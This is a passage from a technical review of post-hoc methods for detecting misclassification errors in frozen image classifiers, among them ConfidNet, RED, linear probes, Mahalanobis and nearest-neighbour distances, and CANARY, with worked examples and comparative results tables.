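On raw outputs, DOCTOR slightly outperforms Rel-U in all four CIFAR settings, although it does not learn from labelled mistakes. Rel-U's lead on CIFAR therefore depends on combining the matrix with a tuned temperature and perturbation.

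On ImageNet, by contrast, Rel-U accepts 24 percentage points fewer errors than DOCTOR on raw outputs, but fitting one temperature for DOCTOR closes 21 points of that gap. The subtraction in the formula for $D$ may explain this. If the network spreads probability over irrelevant classes as much on correct predictions as on wrong ones, the two averages nearly cancel, and the matrix removes most of that probability from the score. A low temperature has the same effect with a single constant. Rel-U still leads the calibrated DOCTOR by 2 to 4 points, which may come from information about which classes the network confuses.

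On CIFAR-10, the learned matrix resembles the classifier's confusion matrix. Most misclassified dogs were labelled as cats and vice versa, and the learned matrix has a high cat–dog entry.

Dadalto and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the classifier's hidden features, using the same tuning images and a right-or-wrong target. It performed much worse than Rel-U, despite having far more information. On the ResNet-34 trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the network accepted 63.3% of the errors on CIFAR-100 and 33.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.9% and 25.8% for untuned MSP. Training on a right-or-wrong target leads to the ideal score only with enough examples, and this tuning set evidently had too few for such a flexible model.

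### Probes in the intermediate layers

One way to make features easier to use is to translate them into class probabilities first. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, attached a linear classifier, called a probe, to the output of each layer of a frozen network:

$$\hat y_i=\text{softmax}(W_ix_i+b_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the output of layer $i$. Each probe learns to predict the class of the image. The meta-model then takes the outputs of all the probes and learns to predict whether the classifier is right. For a ten-class network with 17 probes, that makes 170 inputs instead of many thousands of activations. An image that the early probes call a ship and the last layer calls a truck is suspicious, and the meta-model can learn how much such disagreements matter.

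Chen and colleagues divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 30,000 for the classifier, 10,000 for the probes and meta-model, and 10,000 for choosing settings. For the meta-model, they tried logistic regression and gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They also ran the same meta-models on the classifier's final probabilities alone. In a second condition, they replaced 30% of the labels with random wrong ones but kept the test labels clean.

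| Score | Error AUROC, clean labels | Error AUROC, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Boosting on final probabilities | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on probes | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Boosting on probes | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With clean labels, the probes did not improve on MSP, and logistic regression did worse, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not identify. The split also lowered the network's accuracy, from 92.5% with all 50,000 training images to 90.4% with 30,000. Someone with clean labels would have done better to train the classifier on all the images and keep MSP.

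With noisy labels the gain is large. A meta-model can learn from wrong labels because noise of this kind preserves the ranking of predictions by their chance of being correct, although it makes the ranking slower to learn. A correct prediction agrees with its given label 70% of the time, while a wrong one agrees only when the random replacement matches it, with probability 0.3/9, or 3.3%. If a prediction has a chance $q$ of being correct, its average target is $0.033+0.667q$, which still increases with $q$.

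The classifier also learned from noisy labels, which made its own probabilities worse. Boosting on those probabilities recovers 0.06 of AUROC, and the probes recover another 0.08, so the earlier layers contained information about errors that the final output had lost. Real label noise is rarely this uniform. If annotators make the same mistakes as the network, the meta-model will learn to assign high confidence to those mistakes.

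### ConfidNet and the probability of the true class

A right-or-wrong target gives a narrow miss and a gross error the same value. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with the true class probability (TCP), which is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. If the network gives 0.55 to cat and 0.43 to dog, the TCP is 0.55 if the true class is cat and 0.43 if it is dog. A TCP above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, because no other class can have a higher probability. A TCP below $1/C$ guarantees an error, because the largest of $C$ probabilities is at least $1/C$. Between these limits, a right and a wrong prediction can have the same TCP.

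Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so a second network, ConfidNet, has to predict the TCP. It consists of five dense layers on top of the features just before the classifier's last layer, and a final sigmoid keeps its output $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1. It learns from the classifier's own training images by minimising the squared error

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat c(x_n)-\text{TCP}(x_n,y_n)\bigr)^2.$$

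Training has two stages. In the first, the classifier is frozen and training updates only the new layers. In the second, ConfidNet gets its own copy of the encoder, the part of the classifier that computes the features, and fine-tunes that copy together with the new layers. This stage uses a lower learning rate and switches off dropout, the random removal of activations during training. The original encoder still produces the predictions, so they do not change and ConfidNet remains a post-hoc method. However, each new image must then pass through two encoders, which roughly doubles the computation.

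Corbière and colleagues support using TCP as the target by showing that it separates correct CIFAR-10 predictions from wrong ones much better than MSP does. This is weak evidence, because TCP uses the true label. An indicator of whether each prediction is right also uses the label, and it separates them perfectly. With either target, the difficulty is predicting it without the label.

The best possible ConfidNet is not quite the ideal score. Minimising squared error leads to the average of the target given the input. Write $\pi_k(x)$ for the true probability of class $k$ and $p_k(x)$ for the network's. Then ConfidNet approaches

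$$\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,p_k(x).$$

If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, a perfect ConfidNet would output $\sum_k p_k^2$, which the Gini index and DOCTOR also use. For example, one image might have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, and another might have 0.6 for one class and 0.1 for each of four others. Both predictions are correct with probability 0.6, but a perfect ConfidNet would score them 0.52 and 0.40. With unlimited data, training on whether each prediction is right or wrong would rank predictions better.

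With limited data, the TCP target worked better. The table gives the precision-recall area for errors under four training losses in the same framework.

| Target and loss | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, squared error | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| Right or wrong, cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| Right or wrong, focal loss (stresses hard cases) | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| Ranking loss on small batches | 0.481 | 0.440 |
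| No training (MSP) | 0.482 | 0.454 |

The loss that aims directly at ranking did worst and did not beat MSP on either dataset. Corbière and colleagues attribute TCP's advantage to its finer information about each prediction, which matters most when there are few errors. A variant that divides TCP by MSP supports this explanation. It gives 1 for every correct prediction and less for every error, which removes the differences among correct predictions. It did worse than TCP on CIFAR-10 (0.488) but better on CamVid (0.514 against 0.505), a set of street scenes where the network labels every pixel and each pixel counts as an example.

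In a longer version of the work, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, averaged the results over five runs.

| Network and data | Precision-recall area for errors, MSP | ConfidNet | Error AUROC, MSP | ConfidNet | AURC, MSP | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hidden-layer network, MNIST (digits) | 0.473 | 0.597 | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
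| Small convolutional network, SVHN | 0.462 | 0.486 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.0056 | 0.0055 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.0127 | 0.0118 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.1132 | 0.1085 |

ConfidNet improved every measure in every row, but AUROC rose by only 0.002 to 0.013. The gains in area under the precision-recall curve were much clearer. A reviewer who checks the least confident predictions would find a higher share of errors, though the overall ranking changes little.

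The fine-tuned copy of the encoder accounts for much of the gain on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the first stage alone reached a precision-recall area of 0.713, the same as MSP, and the second stage raised it to 0.736. On MNIST with a small convolutional network, the first stage raised the area from 0.361 to 0.445, and the second raised it only to 0.455.

The target explains part of this. For a correct prediction, the true class is the predicted class, so TCP equals MSP. The CIFAR-100 network was right on 95.6% of its training images, and on those ConfidNet learned to reproduce a number the classifier already supplies. Only the other 4.4%, where TCP differs from MSP, could provide new information.

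*Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) predicts the same target, but instead of using an existing frozen classifier, it trains one with a special loss that makes the predicted probabilities less extreme. Its improvements therefore combine the effects of a new score and a new classifier.

### Learning a correction to MSP

If MSP is already a good score, a meta-model can spend its few labelled errors on correcting it. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, call their version RED. Each labelled prediction has a target $c$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and RED learns to predict the residual

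$$r=c-\text{MSP}.$$

A wrong prediction with an MSP of 0.9 has a residual of −0.9, and a correct one has a residual of +0.1. For a new input, RED adds the predicted residual to the MSP.

The residual model is a Gaussian process, which bases its prediction on similar examples in the labelled data. Similarity here has two parts, one for the raw inputs and one for the full vectors of softmax probabilities, and a kernel function adds them together. The predicted residual for a new input is

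$$\hat r=k^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}r,$$

where $k$ holds its similarities to the labelled examples, $K$ holds their similarities to one another, $r$ their residuals, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Training chooses the settings of the kernel that make the observed residuals most likely under the model. It uses the classifier's training images together with the validation images from the same training run.

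Suppose the only labelled example is a wrong prediction with an MSP of 0.9, the noise variance is 1, and the kernel gives every example a similarity of 1 to itself. A new prediction, also with an MSP of 0.9, has a similarity of 0.5 to the mistake. Its residual is 0.5/(1 + 1) × (−0.9) = −0.225, so its score drops to 0.675. If its similarity to the mistake were 0, its score would stay at 0.9.

Far from any labelled example, RED reduces to MSP, which is useful when errors are few. ConfidNet, by contrast, can give an unfamiliar input any score. RED also estimates a variance for each residual, but it ranks errors using only the mean.

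Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 mostly small UCI datasets, with ten runs on each. Among eight scores, RED had the best average rank for error AUROC, 1.65, followed by MSP with 2.80. ConfidNet averaged 5.97, well behind MSP, the baseline it is meant to improve on. RED's AUROC was significantly higher than MSP's on 61 datasets, significantly lower on one, and not significantly different on 60. RED lost most of its advantage when a Bayesian linear model replaced the Gaussian process. The original version had a higher AUROC than the linear version on 88 datasets and a lower AUROC on none.

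The results on images are smaller but consistent. They are average precision for detecting errors, a close relative of the precision-recall area.

| Network and data | MSP | RED | ConfidNet | Plain Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.471 | 0.499 | 0.458 | 0.407 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.483 | 0.064 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.721 | 0.292 |

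The last column suggests that much of RED's performance comes from starting with MSP, since a Gaussian process without that starting point does badly on all three networks. ConfidNet's results here are hard to compare with those of Corbière and colleagues because Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every method the logits as inputs, so ConfidNet had neither the richer features nor its own encoder.

RED cannot learn from a classifier that makes no mistakes on its training and validation images. The RED paper suggests reserving some data on which the classifier makes at least one error, though RED would learn very little from a single error.

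### Training on classes instead of mistakes

Another way around the scarcity of errors is to train the second model on class labels, which every image has. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022) connect small layers to several points inside a frozen network and combine the layers' outputs into one value per class. The exponentials of these values, $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_C$, define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average probability for class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha$s. With three classes, (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give an average of 0.8 for the first class, but the second set represents much more certainty about that figure.

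For an image of class $y$, training maximises

$$\psi(\alpha_y)-\psi(\alpha_0)-\lambda\,\text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr).$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to a logarithm for large values, so the first two terms approximate the log-probability of the true class. The last term penalises distance from a uniform distribution over the possible sets of class probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Shen and colleagues train on the classifier's own training images. They stop when a measure of uncertainty on validation data is at its best, because stopping at the highest accuracy can leave the model overconfident.

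For detecting errors, the score is either the entropy or the maximum of the average probabilities. Both depend only on the ratios $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, so (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) get the same confidence. The score therefore doesn't depend on the spread of the Dirichlet distribution, even though that spread is the main reason for using one. The spread matters more for recognising unknown classes, where the method has its largest gains.

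On CIFAR-10, the meta-model's maximum probability reached an error AUROC of 0.922, against 0.921 for the original network. On CIFAR-100 it was lower, 0.858 against 0.868. The precision-recall area for errors rose from 0.466 to 0.542 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.657 to 0.682 on CIFAR-100. But the meta-model was scored on errors in its own predictions, which may differ from the frozen classifier's. A random ranking has a precision-recall area equal to the error rate, so if the meta-model makes more errors, that could explain why this area rose while the AUROC stayed about the same or fell.

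The same experiments include the linear probes of Chen and colleagues, trained on a validation set. The probes had lower AUROCs than MSP on all three datasets: 0.949 against 0.967 on MNIST, 0.902 against 0.921 on CIFAR-10, and 0.803 against 0.868 on CIFAR-100. Together with the original results, this makes it unlikely that probes help a classifier trained on clean labels.

Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks*, take a score from information theory. Pointwise V-information, or PVI, compares two models that predict the class. One, $g$, sees the input. The other, $g_\varnothing$, does not, so the best it can do is learn how common each class is. In its usual definition, the value for a predicted class $\hat y$ is

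$$\text{PVI}(x\to\hat y)=\log_2 g(\hat y\mid x)-\log_2 g_\varnothing(\hat y).$$

The V in PVI stands for the family that both models come from. Wongso and colleagues found that PVI matched or beat existing post-hoc scores on standard image benchmarks. It also beat two other information measures, pointwise mutual information and a variant that uses random projections of the data. Replacing softmax outputs with PVI also improved some other confidence methods.

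If all classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10, the second term of the formula is the same for every prediction, so PVI ranks predictions by $g(\hat y\mid x)$ alone. If $g$ were the frozen classifier itself, this ranking would be the same as MSP's. On balanced benchmarks, any improvement in ranking over MSP must therefore come from a $g$ that differs from the classifier.

When classes differ in frequency, PVI gives higher scores to predictions of rare ones. A probability of 0.8 for a class that makes up half the data gives 0.68 bits, while 0.7 for a class that makes up 1% gives 6.1 bits. If the probabilities are accurate, the second prediction is more likely to be wrong despite its higher PVI. A user whose classes differ greatly in frequency should therefore compare PVI with MSP on labelled data before adopting it.

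### Detectors and reasoning models

The same approach extends to models that do more than assign one label to an image, such as object detectors. A detector proposes hundreds of boxes per photograph, most of them wrong, so it can supply many more mistakes to learn from. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, trained boosted decision trees to predict whether each candidate box from a frozen detector contains a person. A box counted as valid if its overlap with a labelled person, divided by the total area the two cover, was at least a half. They had 254,141 valid boxes and 150,000 invalid ones, far more mistakes than any of the image classifiers provided.

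On 320 test photographs with 7,278 people, they varied the inputs of the trees and kept the labels the same.

| Inputs to the score | People found | Unmatched boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own scores, best tuned merging of boxes | 5,856 | 1,443 |
| Probabilities of person and background | 5,767 | 1,423 |
| All 91 class probabilities | 5,708 | 1,424 |
| The same, plus the box's position and shape | 5,719 | 1,408 |
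| The same, plus agreement with the detector's final boxes | 5,994 | 1,504 |

Adding more class probabilities did not help, and neither of the first two learned scores beat careful use of the detector's own score. The improvement came from the last three of the 100 inputs, which describe how well a candidate box agrees with the boxes the detector normally keeps. With these inputs, the system found 275 more people but also produced 96 more unmatched boxes. In a separate test on 319 photographs, the full version found 300 people that the tuned baseline had missed and lost 144 that the baseline had found, a net gain of 156. Unlike rescoring a fixed label, rescoring candidate boxes changes which objects the system reports.

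Confidence has proved harder to estimate for large reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares confidence scores for these models in high-stakes fields. On one dataset, two estimators that used graph neural networks, which process linked pieces of data, had AUROCs of 0.508 and 0.522, barely better than chance.

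## Do distances in feature space reveal errors that the outputs miss?

Two images can have identical logits but very different features. Suppose a network describes each image with two features, but its last layer uses only the first. The training images of cats cluster around (0, 0) and those of dogs around (4, 0). Images at (1, 0) and (1, 6) then get the same logits, so every score that uses only the outputs treats them alike. But the first image is close to the training cats, while the second is far from every training image, so there is little reason to trust its predicted label. Distance methods compare features, and treat a prediction as doubtful if the input is far from the training examples or close to examples of another class.

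Real networks also lose information between the features and the score. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and, on ImageNet, 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that even when the logits preserve every feature, MSP reduces them to one number. On a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 directions leave MSP essentially unchanged. But the same is true of any single score, even an ideal one. The features contain more information than MSP does, but whether the extra information concerns errors is an empirical question.

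### Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the distance to the predicted class with the distance to its nearest rival. The method has two steps:

1. Group the labelled training examples by class. For each example, find the radius that encloses ten examples of its class, and drop a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples with the largest radii. These are probably outliers.
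2. For a new input, measure the distance $d_{\text{pred}}$ to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and the distance $d_{\text{other}}$ to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The score is

$$\xi(x)=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}.$$

If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the image is 2 units from the nearest cat and 6 from the nearest dog, its score is 3. If the nearest dog is 1 unit away instead, the score is 0.5, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would choose "dog". A strange image 20 units from the nearest cat and 22 from the nearest dog scores 1.1, so inputs far from everything also tend to score low.

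Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-separated classes, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Agreement does not guarantee correctness, because even the best classifier makes many mistakes where the classes overlap. The theorem does not guarantee that those mistakes will receive low scores.

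On five small UCI datasets, the Trust Score detected errors better than the confidence of neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the score did little or no better than the network's own confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 experiment "essentially a negative result". Using a different layer or reducing the dimensions to 20 made little difference.

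### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances

The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaces individual examples with class averages. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an input. The first step is to compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class's training features. The second is to subtract from each training example the mean of its class and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all these differences together. The score of a new input is then

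$$M(x)=\max_c\,-\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr),$$

the negative squared distance to the closest class mean. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. If uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a displacement of 5 along the first adds 25 to the squared distance, but the same displacement along the second adds only 1.

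The score is a log-density, up to constants, if each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the shared covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that such classes would produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussian features, since a softmax layer can sit on top of features with any distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption.

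Their own score avoids it. They divide every feature vector by its length, store the vectors of all the training images, and score a new input by the negative distance to its $k$-th nearest stored vector, without using class labels. They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100.

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and they do this well. Sun and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network and set each score's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. Across five sets of unrelated images, MSP wrongly accepted 57.7% on average, the Mahalanobis score 37.9% and the nearest-neighbour score 29.2%.

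### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

The Mahalanobis score can rank a familiar but ambiguous image above an unusual one that is easier to classify, even when the score's own assumptions hold. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that, after rescaling by the covariance, the cats' mean is at (0, 0) and the dogs' at (2, 0). An image at (1, 0), halfway between the two, has a squared distance of 1 from each, so its score is −1, but either label is wrong half the time. An image at (0, 3) has squared distances of 9 and 13, so its score is −9. Under the Gaussian model, its odds of being a cat are $e^{(13-9)/2}$, about 7 to 1, so the label "cat" is wrong only 12% of the time. The halfway image still has the higher score, because the score uses only the smaller distance, while the chance of error depends on the difference between the two.

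The nearest-neighbour score has the same weakness, because an image in a region crowded with both cats and dogs has many close neighbours. The Trust Score, however, compares classes. A simplified version that takes the ratio of the distances to the two means gives 1 for the halfway image and 1.2 for the other, which ranks them correctly.

The usual tests for detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't penalise this weakness. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) notes that these tests count every validation image as familiar, including those the network misclassifies, so a detector does better if it gives errors high scores. On ImageNet, MSP trails newer methods in this kind of test but performs about as well once the misclassified images are removed. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that many advanced detectors separate correct predictions from errors less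 well than MSP does. Similarity between classes is a problem for these scores even in detecting unfamiliar inputs, the task they were built for. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that they complement MSP well when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training data, but add little when the images are similar to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that distance in feature space is the wrong criterion even for unfamiliarity.

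### Distances to right and wrong predictions

Heng and Soh also use distances, but they first run the frozen classifier on its labelled training images and divide the images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. A new input gets a high score if it is close to the first group and far from the second. The region halfway between cats and dogs contains many training images, but the classifier gets many of them wrong, so a new image there gets a low score.

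Their neighbour score, $\Delta$-KNN, finds the $k$ nearest examples in each group. With $u_i$ for the distance to the $i$-th nearest correctly classified example and $v_i$ for the distance to the $i$-th nearest wrongly classified one,

$$s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log v_i-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log u_i.$$

Suppose two images both have correctly classified neighbours at a distance of 0.5, but the nearest misclassified examples are 1.0 from the first image and 0.6 from the second. Their $\Delta$-KNN scores are $\log 2=0.69$ and $\log 1.2=0.18$. A score that used only the correctly classified examples would be the same for both images. Multiplying all the distances by ten would leave both $\Delta$-KNN scores unchanged, because the method measures the relative distance to the two groups, not how unfamiliar the input is.

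By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the ideal ranking follows $p_c/p_w$, the density ratio of right to wrong predictions. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour gives an estimate of each density. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^d$, so if it contains $k$ of $N$ examples, the density is roughly proportional to $k/(Nr^d)$. Dividing the estimate for correct examples by the one for wrong examples gives

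$$\log\frac{\hat p_c}{\hat p_w}=d\,(\log v_k-\log u_k)+\log\frac{N_w}{N_c},$$

where $N_c$ and $N_w$ are the sizes of the two groups. The last term is the same for every input, so it does not matter for the ranking that mistakes are rarer. Heng and Soh prove that the score based on the $k$-th neighbour is optimal in the limit where both groups and $k$ grow without bound while $k$ becomes a vanishing share of each group. The densities must also be continuous and bounded away from zero. With $k=25$ and hundreds of features, real applications are far from this limit, as Heng and Soh acknowledge. Averaging over the $k$ neighbours instead of using only the last improved their results slightly.

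Their Mahalanobis version, $\Delta$-MDS, fits the class means and the shared covariance twice, once to the correctly classified examples and once to the mistakes, which it groups by their true class. It then subtracts one Mahalanobis score from the other:

$$s_{\Delta\text{-MDS}}(x)=M_c(x)-M_w(x).$$

This score is optimal if the features of all correctly classified inputs follow one Gaussian distribution and those of all wrongly classified inputs follow another. The subtraction then equals $2\log(p_c/p_w)$ plus a constant. But the method uses the closest of many class means in each group, which corresponds to a mixture of Gaussians. The theorem is therefore only a rough guide, and it is least accurate where classes overlap, because more than one component of the mixture matters there.

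Finally, Heng and Soh add the logit margin with a weight $\lambda$:

$$s(x)=s_{\Delta}(x)+\lambda\,(z_1-z_2).$$

If each part is the logarithm of a density ratio, adding the parts multiplies the ratios. If the distance raises the odds of a correct prediction fivefold and the margin raises them threefold, the sum with equal weights raises them fifteenfold. This is right if the two parts are independent evidence, but it counts any evidence they share twice. Formally, the true densities must be proportional to such products, which is hard to check. In practice, Heng and Soh choose $\lambda$ so that the two terms have similar magnitudes.

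### Results on images

Heng and Soh tested CLIP, EVA and a standard ResNet-50. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and it classifies a photograph by comparing it with a text description of each class. EVA is a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100. Each average covers ImageNet alone and three test sets that mix ImageNet with newly collected photographs, with sketches, or with heavily corrupted images.

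| Score | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, average | EVA, ImageNet | EVA, average | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.08 | 11.5 | 3.32 | 5.43 | 9.67 | 16.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 13.9 | 4.01 | 5.60 | 21.2 | 39.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 10.5 | 13.1 | 4.00 | 5.56 | 28.8 | 36.4 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 7.39 | 2.33 | 4.11 | 8.61 | 16.2 |
| $\Delta$-MDS | 5.00 | 7.81 | 2.56 | 4.18 | 13.0 | 21.1 |
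| $\Delta$-KNN | 4.60 | 7.32 | 2.60 | 4.31 | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| $\Delta$-MDS plus margin | 4.13 | 6.51 | 2.26 | 3.86 | 8.33 | 15.8 |
| $\Delta$-KNN plus margin | 3.98 | 6.43 | 2.31 | 4.00 | 8.48 | 16.0 |

The original distance scores do worse than MSP on all three networks. On the ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score has a NAURC of 1.08 on plain ImageNet, which is worse than a random ranking. Including the classifier's mistakes more than halves the nearest-neighbour AURC on CLIP and lowers it by about a third on EVA.

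MSP is a weak baseline for CLIP, so comparing the new scores with its AURC of 9.08 makes them look better than they are. The margin, at 4.83, is a fairer baseline. MSP and the raw max logit have the same AURC there, which suggests that CLIP's softmax outputs were almost flat. When the logits differ very little, MSP is close to $(1+z_1-\bar z)/C$, where $z_1$ is the largest logit and $\bar z$ is the mean, so the second-largest logit hardly affects it. A lower temperature would have moved MSP's ranking towards the margin's without using any new information.

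From there, the best sum lowers AURC by 18% on CLIP, but by only 3% on EVA and the ResNet-50. In NAURC, the gains on plain ImageNet are 0.059 for CLIP, 0.006 for EVA and 0.012 for the ResNet-50. Cattelan and Silva would not have counted the gain on EVA, because it is below their cut-off of 0.01.

The distances alone show the same order. $\Delta$-KNN beats the margin on CLIP, beats only MSP on EVA, and loses to both on the ResNet-50. One possible reason is that CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels, so its mistakes on the training images should resemble its mistakes on new ones. The other two networks had already fitted the images from which their examples of mistakes come. Heng and Soh did not test this explanation, and the networks also differ in size and architecture.

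The best distance also depends on the network. $\Delta$-MDS does better on EVA and the ResNet-50, and $\Delta$-KNN on CLIP. Heng and Soh attribute this to the softmax training of the first two, which fits the Gaussian assumption better. On CLIP, combining the two distances did not help (4.68), and combining the two logit scores, MSP and the margin, gave 4.82, almost the same as the margin alone. The gain on CLIP therefore comes from combining features with logits.

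The pattern is similar on the mixed test sets. Without plain ImageNet, EVA's average AURC is 6.14 for MSP, 4.71 for the margin and 4.39 for $\Delta$-MDS plus the margin. The ResNet-50 departs from the pattern on the mixture with sketches, where MSP has an AURC of 23.4, better than the margin (24.5) and both sums (24.1 and 24.3). Heng and Soh tested CLIP on three further mixtures that cover only some of the 1,000 classes. Over all seven test sets, its average falls from 5.67 with the margin to 5.01 with $\Delta$-KNN plus the margin. They compare this 5.01 with EVA's 3.86, which covers only four test sets. CLIP's average on those four is 6.43, so EVA's lead is larger than they state.

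Ordinary distances are more useful when some inputs belong to classes outside the network's label set. On four such test sets, EVA's average AURC was 8.20 with MSP, 6.80 with the margin and 6.60 with the original Mahalanobis score. $\Delta$-MDS lowered it to 5.70, and adding the margin did not improve it further.

### Text, and a missing comparison

The gains are smaller on Amazon product reviews, which Heng and Soh classified with DistilBERT, a compact language model. MSP had an AURC of 12.2 and the margin 12.4, while the best combination, $\Delta$-MDS plus MSP, reached 11.9. On a shifted set of reviews, the same combination lowered AURC from 13.9 to 13.6. Using the classifier's mistakes helped much more than adding MSP did. On the ordinary reviews, the original Mahalanobis score had an AURC of 20.6, and $\Delta$-MDS had 12.7. But that only brought the distance to about the level of MSP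 and the margin, which need nothing beyond the network's output.

MaxLogit-pNorm was not among the baselines. Across Cattelan and Silva's 84 networks, its average gain in NAURC was 0.014 larger than the plain margin's. The best sums beat the margin by about as much on EVA (0.015) and the ResNet-50 (0.012), averaged over the four test sets. On supervised networks, normalising the logits might therefore achieve as much as storing and searching the training features. The sums' advantage on CLIP is larger, so normalisation seems less likely to match it, although CLIP was not among the 84 networks either.

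### Why distance made the ranking worse on CIFAR-10

*ShiftGuard* reports that adding a feature-space distance to a logistic regression on maximum softmax probability and entropy lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.9235 to 0.8814, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The distance alone reached 0.8224.

The distance was simpler than any of Heng and Soh's. It measured how far an image was from the average of the correctly classified images in its predicted class. It rescaled each of the 512 features separately, so it ignored correlations between them. It also made no use of the 69 misclassified images among the 1,000 reference images, so it contained no direct information about where the classifier makes mistakes.

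A weak signal should do little harm if the combination gives it little weight, so the way the scores were combined probably matters too. MSP values cluster near 1. If a prediction has only one serious rival class, a margin of 8 gives an MSP of 0.9997 and a margin of 12 gives 0.999994. That difference is less than half a percent of MSP's standard deviation on the images used for fitting, so a trivial difference in distance can reverse the order of the two predictions. In Heng and Soh's sum with the margin, they remain 4 logits apart. The errors in *ShiftGuard* are consistent with this explanation. Among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, adding the distance raised the number of errors from 8 under entropy to 34, but among the top 9,000 the totals were almost equal, 286 against 281. *ShiftGuard* suggests this explanation but does not test it.

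Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, helps separate these explanations, because it also combines MSP with a distance to correctly classified examples only. It removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, since these mainly separate the classes and MSP already reflects them. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It then converts MSP and the distance into percentiles $s_m$ and $s_r$ among correct validation predictions, with high values for confident and typical inputs, and combines them as

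$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r.$$

The percentiles spread out the predictions that cluster near an MSP of 1, and the weight $w$ maximizes error AUROC on validation data. The table shows average error AUROC over 77 altered versions of ImageNet.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
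| Nearest neighbour | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

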